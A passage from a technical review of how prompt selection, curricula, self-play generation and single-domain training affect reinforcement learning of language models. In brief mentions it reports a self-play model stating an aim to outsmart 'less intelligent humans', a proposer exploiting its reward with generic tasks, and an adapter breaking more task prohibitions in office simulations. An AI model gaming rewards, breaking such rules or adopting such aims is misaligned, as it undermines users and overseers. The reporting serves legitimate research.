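Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare curricula with different alternatives. In their proof, Parashar and colleagues compare a curriculum with training on hard tasks alone. NVIDIA's experiment compares one with random draws from a collection that probably contained many easy prompts. Mordig and colleagues drew equally from every difficulty level in their random runs, so easy and hard tasks were available throughout. A curriculum should help least in that comparison, and theirs made no consistent difference.

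Whether an easy-to-hard order helps also depends on the model's starting ability. The case for it is strongest when the model solves none of the hardest problems, because it then gets no learning signal from them. Training on easier problems first may improve the model enough to solve some of the hard ones, provided that the easier problems exercise the same skills. A model that already solves 4% of the hardest problems can learn from them immediately, so an easy-to-hard order only delays that learning.

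A result can reverse when success is measured differently. In the *POPE* experiments, adding easy problems to the training set sharply lowered the model's success on the hard ones but raised its score on AIME 2025, a test of general competition maths. The answer might also differ if the measure were speed. Mordig and colleagues compared final accuracy after a fixed number of updates, so an order that reached the same accuracy in half the time would have looked no better.

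These experiments give developers little reason to impose a strict order on a collection that already ranges from easy to hard. The fixed order gained 0.8 points over ordinary GRPO on GSM8K and nothing consistent on Mordig and colleagues' puzzles. Re-selecting prompts by current pass rate has better support from the filtering and prediction experiments in earlier sections, though on GSM8K, staying in the middle band did no better than ordinary GRPO. None of these experiments compares two orders of exactly the same prompts, with equal compute, on a model that fails the hard tasks completely. Parashar and colleagues come closest, but their schedule changes the proportions of easy and hard prompts along with the order.

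## Does choosing prompts well raise the final level or only the speed?

A selection method that puts a model three points ahead after 200 steps may have raised the level the model can eventually reach, or it may only have helped the model get there sooner. Most of the runs described so far were too short to show which. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which design choices still help in long runs. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour.) They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

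They summarise each run by fitting a curve to its pass rate:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $R_C$ is the pass rate after C GPU-hours. A is the final level, which the curve approaches but never exceeds. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

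For ScaleRL on an 8-billion-parameter model, the fit gives A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542. On this curve, the pass rate levels off at 61%. The model makes half its gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours, about 70% by 4,000 hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000.

A run that improves slowly can still reach a higher final level. When Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model had made only 34% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, but its final level was 0.645. In work on prompt selection, it is probably more common to mistake faster learning for a higher final level. Suppose the total gain is 30 points and a method only lowers $C_{\text{mid}}$, the compute needed to reach half of that gain, from 2,542 to 1,900 GPU-hours. The method is 3 points ahead of the ordinary run after 4,000 GPU-hours, but less than a tenth of a point ahead after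 50,000.

### Two rounds of tests

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes one at a time on a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two of the changes concerned prompts, and both raised A. One dropped zero-variance prompts from each batch without replacing them, and the other permanently removed any prompt whose pass rate had reached 0.9.

In the second round, they started from the full recipe, reversed one component at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the versions all reached about the same final level, within an error margin of 0.02, and differed mainly in efficiency. The paper concludes that curriculum mainly affects efficiency.

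The second round is better evidence about final levels. At 4,000 GPU-hours, a run like ScaleRL's still has 30% of its gain to make, so A is an extrapolation. The fits also exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so the first-round runs have at most about 17 measurements for estimating three parameters. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit, and any change that steadies such a run can look like a higher ceiling. Computing the output layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in the first round, but removing this change from the full recipe made little difference to the same model.

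But the second round doesn't fully support the conclusion about curricula. Its seven reversals include the zero-variance filter but not the retirement rule. Only the first round tested the retirement rule directly, and in that test A rose. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Khatri and colleagues list data curriculum under efficiency, and the loss function and numerical precision under a higher final level. On the 8B model, though, reversing either of those two in the full recipe also left A about the same.

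The error margin comes from three runs of the same recipe, whose fitted A varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so two identical runs could differ by 0.03. The tests can rule out a large effect of the zero-variance filter on the final level, but they would not detect a gain of one or two points, which is all that many papers on selection methods claim.

Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curves to a narrow measure, the single-attempt pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from their training dataset, Polaris-53K. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate kept rising, so a method could change performance on other benchmarks without changing A.

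They also did not test dynamic sampling, leaving out the refilling step because they expected it to act like a larger batch. But in their measurements, increasing the batch from 768 rollouts to 2,048 raised A from 0.61 to 0.645. Refilling might therefore raise the final level, but if so, a developer could get the same benefit by using a larger batch.

Finally, the curve assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. The conclusion applies to skipping some prompts in a collection, but not to adding harder problems or hints that make unsolved ones solvable. Those additions change what the model has a chance to learn.

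### Later tests

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *DataFlex-RL*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths, logic and science prompts in 13 ways, using the same GRPO recipe and 12 random seeds for each. Ordinary GRPO raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 42.0 to 49.8. None of the eight methods that selected or reweighted responses clearly beat it. A filter that kept only groups with two or three correct answers out of five gained 0.08 points over ordinary GRPO (95% confidence interval −0.67 to +0.82). None of the three methods that adjusted the mix of subjects during training beat a fixed mix by more than chance could explain, though one came close (+0.61, interval −0.02 to +1.25).

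These runs lasted 300 steps. Even a method that only sped up learning should have been ahead by then, unless all the runs had already levelled off. But the eight methods act after the model has written its answers, and the selection methods don't replace what they drop. The study therefore provides little evidence about dynamic sampling or predictors, which change the prompts that get rollouts.

*CircuitLens* (2026), which selects prompts using signals from inside the network, suggests that the benefit of selection depends on the collection of problems. Its selection beat random choice by up to 2.9% on DAPO's varied set of problems but made no detectable difference on a narrow set of olympiad problems. The best prompts also depended on the model. Unfamiliar problems helped a 7B model but were too hard for a 1.5B one.

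Other work questions whether short runs can reveal a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted both ScaleRL's curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Over those steps the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the runs continued to step 350, the one trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code bent towards a plateau. Predictions were accurate on maths benchmarks but less so on coding and planning. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also uses ScaleRL's curve, but treats the fitted ceiling as a supplement to long runs because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

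Much of the final level may also be determined before reinforcement learning begins. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99, and the correlation grew stronger with longer reinforcement learning.

### Steps, rollouts and GPU-hours

Whether a method is faster depends on what the experimenter counts. Suppose an ordinary training step uses 2,048 rollouts, which take 4 GPU-hours to generate, and updating the weights takes 1 more. (Khatri and colleagues split their machines in the same proportion, with 64 of 80 GPUs generating answers.) Suppose also that uniform sampling reaches the target accuracy in 1,000 steps. Dynamic sampling needs only 600, but it discards half of its groups because their rewards are equal, so it generates twice as many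 rollouts per step. A predictor needs 800 steps and no extra rollouts, but the prompts it picks lead to answers that are 30% longer, so both generation and updating take more time.

| Method | Steps | Total rollouts | GPU-hours per step | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 2.05 million | 5 | 5,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 600 | 2.46 million | 9 | 5,400 |
| Predictor | 800 | 1.64 million | 6.5 | 5,200 |

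Dynamic sampling needs the fewest steps, the predictor the fewest rollouts, and uniform sampling the fewest GPU-hours. The hardware can change the GPU-hour ranking. If otherwise idle machines do half of the extra generation, dynamic sampling uses 7 GPU-hours per step and 4,200 in total, the least of the three.

Training steps are the least informative measure of speed, because most of the time goes to generating answers. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) measured this share at 72.9% in one GRPO run. Rollout counts are better, but they don't account for the length of each answer. GPS, the predictor from Qu and colleagues, used up to 69% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling but cut training time by less than half.

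### What a fair comparison needs

- Every method should get the same number of rollouts, as in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), and the paper should also report GPU-hours.
- Each method needs several seeds. In the DataFlex-RL experiment, the method that led after three seeds fell below uniform sampling after 12. The spread of the difficulty filter's results implies that three seeds would have given an interval of about ±2.9 points, wider than most of the gains in this field.
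- The uniform baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. Khatri and colleagues found that changing one clipping threshold in DAPO's loss altered the final level itself, so a badly set baseline can lose for reasons unrelated to prompts.
- Dynamic sampling should be a second baseline, because it already avoids training on useless groups. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) makes this comparison and reports 22% fewer rollouts.
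- The tests should report pass@k as well as pass@1. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the most common pattern was a rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@1024.
- The benchmarks should cover all the subjects in the training set. When Liang and colleagues ranked nine versions of an instruction-tuned model on six benchmarks, five of them maths and none logic, the order was negatively correlated (−0.33) with the order on all 12.
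- Some of the test problems must be newer than the model, or freshly generated.

The last requirement turned out to matter more than most researchers had expected.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards.

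Rewards assigned by coin toss don't depend on whether an answer is right, so their advantages should push the model in no particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule instead biases training toward whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, about 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers using code above 90%.

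However, writing code more often can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would add about 8 points. Using code every time would add 11.5 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute these gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark newer than the model, Qwen reproduced none. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the test's chat format,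 which had lowered its starting score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model to retrieving stored answers.

Contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found them on synthetic problems, using OLMo-2. It compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with a slightly later one that had begun training on selected, task-focused data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The rewarded answers were identical, so this gap can't be explained by the argument in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that accurate models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers get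 rewarded by chance.

In another experiment, they replaced each training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. The best run overstates the typical result, but it shows that training can sometimes produce a large gain from prompts that contain no problem.

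The conflict with the arithmetic result may be smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues described training with random rewards as highly unstable, and the gains that Mao and colleagues report vary widely between runs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes the cause as still unresolved.

In curriculum papers built on Qwen2.5, a large rise over the untrained model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the chosen prompts, because training may only bring out remembered solutions or a familiar format. A comparison with uniform sampling is safer, since both runs start from the same model and use the same test. But a method that fills its batches with groups containing both right and wrong answers makes larger updates, which might bring out what the model already knows sooner and so look like faster learning. The SPEED-RL timings are especially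 vulnerable to this problem because they include how quickly a Qwen2.5-Math model reached 80% on MATH-500. A run with random rewards on the same prompts would show how much of the gain occurs without rewarding correct answers.

This doubt applies less to results on program-generated puzzles, such as MoPPS's gains on Countdown, because a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

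## Can new tasks be generated as the model improves?

A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as the model learns, because fewer of them give mixed rewards. Filters and predictors can find the prompts that still do, but they can't add new ones. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reasoning model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, that had little left to gain from its training problems. Its developers had trained it for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average over six benchmarks by only 0.49 points.

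### Generators with a difficulty setting

A procedural generator is a program that writes random problems of one kind, with a second program to check the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 of them, in areas such as algebra, graph theory, logic and games. Some settings, such as the number of nodes in a graph, control difficulty, and others change only the presentation.

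One generator produces words for the model to spell backwards. Training began with three-letter words, and the words got longer whenever performance exceeded 70% over 20 steps. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned faster this way than with all word lengths equally likely, and finished with higher accuracy even on the longest words, though this is a single comparison on a very narrow task. Mordig and colleagues found no such benefit on their puzzles, but they set their schedules in advance instead of adjusting difficulty to the model's performance.

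Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 generators by hand and let each one adjust its own difficulty. In the sorting generator, level d sets the length of the list at roughly 3 × 1.1^d, which gives three numbers at level 0, about eight at level 10 and 20 at level 20. If x of the N positions are right, the reward is (x/N)^10, so swapping two numbers in a list of 20 still earns 0.35. The level changes like this:

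1. Start with a range that contains only level 0.
2. For each new problem, draw a level at random from the range.
3. Count the correct rollouts at the top level, and calculate the accuracy after about eight problems.
4. If the accuracy is at least 90%, add the next level to the range. Then restart the count.
5. When the range exceeds four levels, drop the lowest.

Once the range is full, three quarters of the problems come from levels on which the model has already scored 90%, so training stays fairly easy. Zeng and colleagues also use dynamic sampling to replace groups in which every response gets the same reward.

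They compared this rule with fixed ranges by training Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the share of useful groups eventually fell to zero. With levels 0 to 100, it stayed above zero but far below the share under the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule did about as well as or better than a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though the test covered almost exactly that range.

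After 400 steps of training on 256 generators together, the generators' top difficulty levels ranged from 0 to 12, so no single range would have suited them all. A fixed range of 0 to 20 did worse than adaptive difficulty for all four models tested, but it is a weak baseline because over a third of its problems were harder than any the adaptive runs had reached.

### How ZAYA1 used the generators

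Washbourne and colleagues used the same 400 generators in the second stage of ZAYA1-8B's reinforcement learning, but they didn't start at level 0. The stage ran for 400 steps of 128 prompts, or about 128 problems per generator. Under the original rule, a generator's level would rise only about five times over that many problems, even if the model never failed. Yet the model could solve problems from some generators beyond level 100, while it rarely solved problems from others even at level 0.

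They therefore began by searching for the level at which the model solved half the problems. The search assumes that the pass rate falls along a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{(d-\mu)/s}}$$

Here μ is the level with a 50% pass rate, and s sets how gradually the pass rate falls as the level rises. With μ = 10 and s = 2, the model solves 50% of problems at level 10, 27% at level 12 and 12% at level 14. The software keeps a pool of candidate values for μ and s. It picks one candidate and usually tests the model at that candidate's 50% level. It then gives more weight to the candidates that best predicted the result.

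During training, the difficulty level rises by one when more than 70% of a group's rollouts succeed and falls by one when they all fail. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 50%, a group raises the level about 4% of the time and almost never lowers it. Increases and decreases become equally likely only at a pass rate of about 35%, so the rule tends to push difficulty past the point where the model succeeds half the time. Washbourne and colleagues report no run without this stage, so its contribution to the final model is unknown.

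### Models that write their own problems

Writing good generators takes expertise. Zeng and colleagues tried having the leading models of 2025 write them, but had trouble with ambiguous instructions, invalid or repetitive problems, and verifiers that mishandled unusual answers. Self-play doesn't need a separate generator for each kind of problem. A proposer model writes individual problems, and a solver learns from attempting them.

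*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python supplies the reference answers, so they are correct even when the model couldn't have worked them out. The software rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs on two runs.

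The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's measured pass rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For a problem with a true pass rate of p and n rollouts, this averages

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight rollouts, the average reward is highest at a pass rate of 26%. The proposer therefore has an incentive to write problems that the solver usually fails.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, apply self-play to maths questions, without Python to check the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agree with it, the proposer earns

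$$1 - 2\,\lvert\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\rvert$$

minus a penalty for repetition. Seven matching answers out of ten earn 0.6, and if a fifth of the batch consists of near-copies of the question, the reward drops to 0.4. The solver then trains on questions with three to seven matching answers. However, agreement isn't the same as correctness. An ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers evenly earns the proposer as much as a sound but difficult one.

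Many later systems rely on outside material to keep the problems sound. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists several, including R-Few, which uses labelled examples, and SPICE, which draws both questions and answers from documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents using an external search environment. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes an earlier system, Self-play SWE-RL, that inserts bugs into code for the solver to repair. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem as a formula, a program and a story, and the solver has to reconstruct the formula and the program from the story.

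### Gains that stop after a few rounds

Huang and colleagues trained the proposer and the solver in turn, with 15 solver steps per round. These are the solver's average maths scores:

| Qwen3 model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

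Larger models peaked later, but all three declined. The 4B model made 84% of its gain in the first 15 steps. Some of that early gain may have come from learning the answer format or bringing out what the model already knew, as in the random-reward experiments. Llama-based OctoThinker models gained only 2 to 3 points.

Wrong reference answers are one likely cause of the decline. Huang and colleagues compared the reference answers for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds with answers from GPT-4o. The two agreed on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second, and 63% in the third. GPT-4o also makes more mistakes on harder questions, so the accuracy of the reference answers may have fallen by less than these figures suggest. When a reference answer is wrong, it is the solver's own most common mistake, and training reinforces it, as in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

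Repetition is another problem. The 4B model's maths average fell from 49.1 to 45.8 without the penalty for near-copies. The penalty compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so a proposer can avoid it by rephrasing the same exercise or returning to it in a later round. *R-Diverse* (2026) encourages variety across rounds and in the skills questions require. Its solver improved for five rounds, whereas R-Zero's typically levelled off or declined after three.

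Proposers can also drift away from useful tasks. *SCOPE* (2026) has a model write tasks based on documents, with a fixed copy of the starting model as judge. Without quality checks, the proposer exploited its reward by writing generic tasks unrelated to the document. *J-Zero* (2026) warns that rewarding difficulty alone can produce near-duplicates and malformed tasks.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested which safeguard matters most, using seven combinations of rewards and checks on each of two program-prediction tasks. Removing the check on what entered the training set caused irreversible collapse, regardless of the rewards. When the solver's reward came from its own outputs, rewarding the proposer according to the true answers even sped up the collapse. One possible reason is that such a proposer learns to propose problems the solver gets wrong, where the solver's reward is least reliable.

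Correctness checks don't cover everything the model writes. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with their method sometimes produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They don't show whether self-play caused this reasoning, but they conclude that such systems still need oversight.

### Adding requirements to existing prompts

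Requests such as "write a cover letter" have no exact verifier, so developers often score the answers with a judge model and a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. If every answer to a prompt meets the criteria about equally well, the scores give little training signal. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes such prompts harder. At the start of each pass through the data, a tutor model compares two of the policy's answers to each prompt. If it can't tell which is better, it adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. For a cover letter, it might require the writer to explain a gap in employment.

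The new prompt keeps the original text and criteria, so any answer that satisfies it also satisfies the old one. The tutor can make an easy prompt harder, but it can't simplify one that the policy always fails.

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 prompts from real chats, with Qwen3-8B as both tutor and judge. These scores average five measures from three instruction-following benchmarks:

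| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.5 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the policy | 51.0 |
| Prompts made harder in advance (Evol-Instruct) | 50.2 |
| Prompts rewritten to suit the policy (EVA) | 51.0 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 52.0 |

The benchmarks test whether a model can satisfy many requirements at once, and training on prompts with added requirements practises the same skill. This overlap can't fully explain the method's lead, because adding requirements to every prompt, or to randomly chosen ones, worked less well. But the method beats the next best ones by less than a point, and the reported error margins cover only repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

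### Generated problems against a fixed pool

The largest reported advantage for generated problems comes from Zeng and colleagues. Training on their generators raised ProRL-1.5B-v2's average by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, compared with 0.49 points from further training on its old problems. Since the model had already exhausted those problems, a new fixed set might also have helped. They also trained another 1.5B model, which had no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning, on either the generators or DeepMath-103K, a fixed set of about 103,000 maths problems. The run on the generators scored about 2 points higher. But the benchmarks included code and logic, which the fixed set didn't cover, and the two runs scored about the same on the AIME tests.

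Zhao and colleagues report that self-play beat the best earlier 7B model by 1.8 points, but the two models had different starting points, and the ranking of the methods depends on the starting model. With the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, self-play averaged 46.8 on code and maths, below the 48.6 from training on 57,000 curated maths problems. With the coding version of Qwen, self-play averaged 50.4, above the 44.3 of the best of three models trained on curated data.

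Huang and colleagues' 4B model averaged 49.9 on seven maths benchmarks after training on its own questions, 50.6 on human-labelled data and 51.0 on a mixture of the two. The mixture's lead over human data comes entirely from one 30-problem AIME test. The model scored highest, 51.3, when they trained it on human data after two rounds of self-play. In that comparison they report 49.0 for human data alone, rather than 50.6, so starting with self-play could add anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4 points.

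A problem can also be valid and solvable without being worth practising. In a student project at Stanford, a small language model wrote puzzles for Countdown, and a solver program removed the impossible ones. Many of the rest used runs of consecutive numbers, such as making 6 from 1, 2, 3 and 4. Replacing half the training prompts with these puzzles left single-attempt accuracy at 43%, and success within 16 attempts fell from 78% to 74%, a difference of two of the 50 test puzzles. In a separate experiment, choosing existing puzzles by the model's current success rate raised single-attempt accuracy from 45% to 49%. The model that wrote the puzzles wasn't trained and didn't adapt to the model learning from them, so the result is weak evidence about self-play, but it shows that filtering for solvability isn't enough to select useful problems.

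A developer could run Zeng and colleagues' generators before training, store thousands of problems at every level, and select from them with the same rule. The results should be similar if the stored levels go high enough. If problems are generated during training, the developer does not have to guess how high the levels must go. One accuracy estimate also applies to every new problem at a level, whereas unrelated maths problems each need a separate prediction.

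A proposer could in theory invent problems that no stored collection contains. Training the proposer has so far added little in *Absolute Zero*, where a proposer that was only prompted came within 1.4 points of a trained one. None of these studies compares a trained proposer with adaptive selection from a large, varied pool at equal compute.

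## What does training on some kinds of task do to performance on others?

Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can raise or lower a model's performance on another, because the model uses the same weights for both. For a small update, the change in the average pass rate on domain i is roughly

$$\Delta J_i \approx \eta \sum_j w_j\,(\nabla J_i \cdot \nabla J_j)$$

where η is the step size, $w_j$ is domain j's share of the training, and $\nabla J_j$ is the direction in weight space that improves domain j fastest. The product of the two gradients, the kind of overlap that Ding and Ye measured between difficulty levels, is negative if practice on j harms i. Between whole domains, researchers more often train a model on one source of tasks and test it on others. With a single source, it is clear where any change came from.

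### Five datasets, one at a time

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained NVIDIA's model separately on five datasets. Both work at Surge AI, the company that built all five datasets and four of the twelve main benchmarks. Each run trained a fresh set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, and left the 120-billion-parameter model itself unchanged. They then compared the model with and without the adapter on the same tasks, with the same tools and settings. These are seven of the results:

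| Training tasks | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in repositories | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Coding in repositories | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.9% | 70.3% | +6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) |
| Single requests with many constraints | MultiChallenge | 58.3% | 66.6% | +8.3 (5.5 to 11.2) |
| Work in a simulated company | AutomationBench | 14.8% | 27.5% | +12.7 (9.3 to 16.2) |
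| Reading charts | Chartography | 39.4% | 50.6% | +11.2 (7.5 to 15.0) |
| Questions about PDFs | GDP.pdf | 10.4% | 24.2% | +13.8 (7.8 to 20.2) |
| Questions about PDFs | AutomationBench | 13.5% | 21.5% | +8.0 (5.2 to 11.0) |

The last row is the only test outside an adapter's own field. AutomationBench consists of 600 office tasks, such as sending invoices or updating a spreadsheet, which the model carries out through software interfaces. The document adapter had practised only with tools for viewing and searching PDFs, yet it achieved nearly two thirds of the gain of the adapter trained on office work. (The two starting scores differ because Mehta and Chen trained the adapters on two slightly different versions of the model.)

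The document adapter also broke rules on more tasks. Many AutomationBench tasks forbid something, such as sending a statement to a client whose balance is below a minimum. The share of tasks with at least one broken rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0% with the document adapter and fell from 37.3% to 32.5% with the office-work adapter. Some of the increase might come from getting further through the tasks, since a model that gives up early has few chances to break a rule. But the office-work adapter got further still and broke rules on fewer tasks. The difference probably comes from the rewards. In the simulated company, changing something that had to stay the same cut the reward to zero or below. The PDF rewards depended on the answer, and a question about a document gives a model little chance to do damage.

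Mehta and Chen report no tests of the coding adapter on charts, for example, or of the chart adapter on code, so their results can't show how much performance each adapter lost in other fields. They also don't compare Surge AI's datasets with anyone else's, so the gains don't show that expert-built tasks work better than cheaper ones. On the eleven benchmarks with recorded token counts, the adapted models wrote 1.23 to 2.07 times as many tokens per attempt as the unadapted models, and some of the improvement may come from this longer output.

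### Skill, format and habit

A model can improve on an unfamiliar benchmark without acquiring a new skill. It may have adapted to the tools and answer format of a particular harness, or picked up a habit such as checking its work before it stops.

The coding adapter's gains depended heavily on the harness and the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it gained 6.3 points in OpenCode, one of the two harnesses it had trained in, and 5.6 in a second run there. In another harness, Terminus 2, it gained 1.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (−2.2 to +5.4). The intervals for the two harnesses overlap, so chance may account for part of the gap. The adapter also gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 but nothing on SWE-bench Verified (−0.5), a difference the harness can't explain because both tests used the same one.

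The coding adapter's gain also depended on reasoning effort. It had trained at medium effort, and on coding tasks from repositories outside the training set it gained 8.6 points at medium effort but only 2.4 at full effort (−0.2 to +5.1). Moving from medium to full effort raised the original model's score from 31.1% to 35.4%, but the adapted model's score fell slightly, from 39.7% to 37.8%.

In chart reading, the adapter gained 11.2 points on Chartography when it could run Python and enlarge parts of the image, but only 0.2 points when it couldn't. It had learned to measure charts with code, but very little about seeing them, which isn't surprising because Mehta and Chen kept the part of the model that processes images fixed. One question asked which country in a certain wage band works the longest hours, and South Korea's bubble straddled the edge of the band. The original model judged by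 eye and answered New Zealand. The adapted model used code to locate the gridlines and the centres of the bubbles, and answered South Korea both times. On another benchmark, ChartMuseum, the share of attempts without any measuring code fell from 67.9% to 44.4%, excluding questions that need only text reasoning.

Much of the document adapter's success at office work seems to come from habits such as looking things up. One task asked for invoices in US dollars at the latest available rates. The original model failed to find the spreadsheet with the rates, used rates it remembered, and logged the wrong amounts. The document adapter kept searching until it found the spreadsheet. Its PDF training had rewarded looking things up, because a remembered figure would have failed whenever the document gave a different one. On AutomationBench tasks that involved a spreadsheet, the share of attempts that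 never opened the spreadsheets or shared files fell from 27.5% to 11.7%. Over all tasks, the share that never opened the inbox or chat fell from 71.5% to 56.8%.

A habit learned on one kind of task can also hurt performance on another. The adapter trained on constraints tended to avoid unrequested formatting, and the share of its answers with unrequested bold text fell from 17.1% to 5.8% on IFBench, a test of precise instructions. One IFBench instruction requires each line to be indented further than the last. The adapter often put the lines in a code block, whose unindented markers broke the pattern, and success on this instruction fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

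The counts over all attempts are better evidence than the individual cases, because Mehta and Chen picked the cases from tasks that only the adapted model had solved. Even the counts show only that habits and scores changed together. A simple test would be to tell the original model to read the inbox and the spreadsheets first, and measure how much of the gap disappears.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, deliberately trained a model in the habit of writing itself useful notes. The model solved several tasks in a row in the same environment and wrote a note after each, which the software added to the instructions for the next. The reward for each step included success on later tasks, so useful notes increased it. In one game, the model crossed a frozen lake by pressing four buttons, and the direction each button moved it changed with every new environment. Training raised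 Qwen3-8B's success on the first task from 18% to 45%. It couldn't rise much further, because the model had no way to know in advance what the buttons did. On the fourth task, success rose from 28% to 76%.

The trained model also improved at a game about combining elements and in a simulated computer terminal. Better notes can't explain all of the improvement, since the model did no better on later terminal tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common. It did do better on later attempts when it repeated the same terminal task.

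### Losses outside the trained domain

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, measured the damage more systematically. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that matches a request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target on a grid. ALFWorld has household chores, and SciWorld has similar but longer tasks in a laboratory. Before these runs, the model had imitated recorded attempts from every environment except Sokoban. Each run had 150 steps, and the success rates are averages over three seeds and the last four checkpoints:

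| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | – |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 points |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 points |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% | −3.7 points |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% | −2.2 points |

All twelve scores outside the trained environment fell. The losses, relative to the starting scores, ranged from 9% after training on SciWorld to 29% after training on ALFWorld. Another table in the paper lists the ALFWorld-trained model's WebShop score as 17.8% instead of 30.5%, which would make that model's losses larger.

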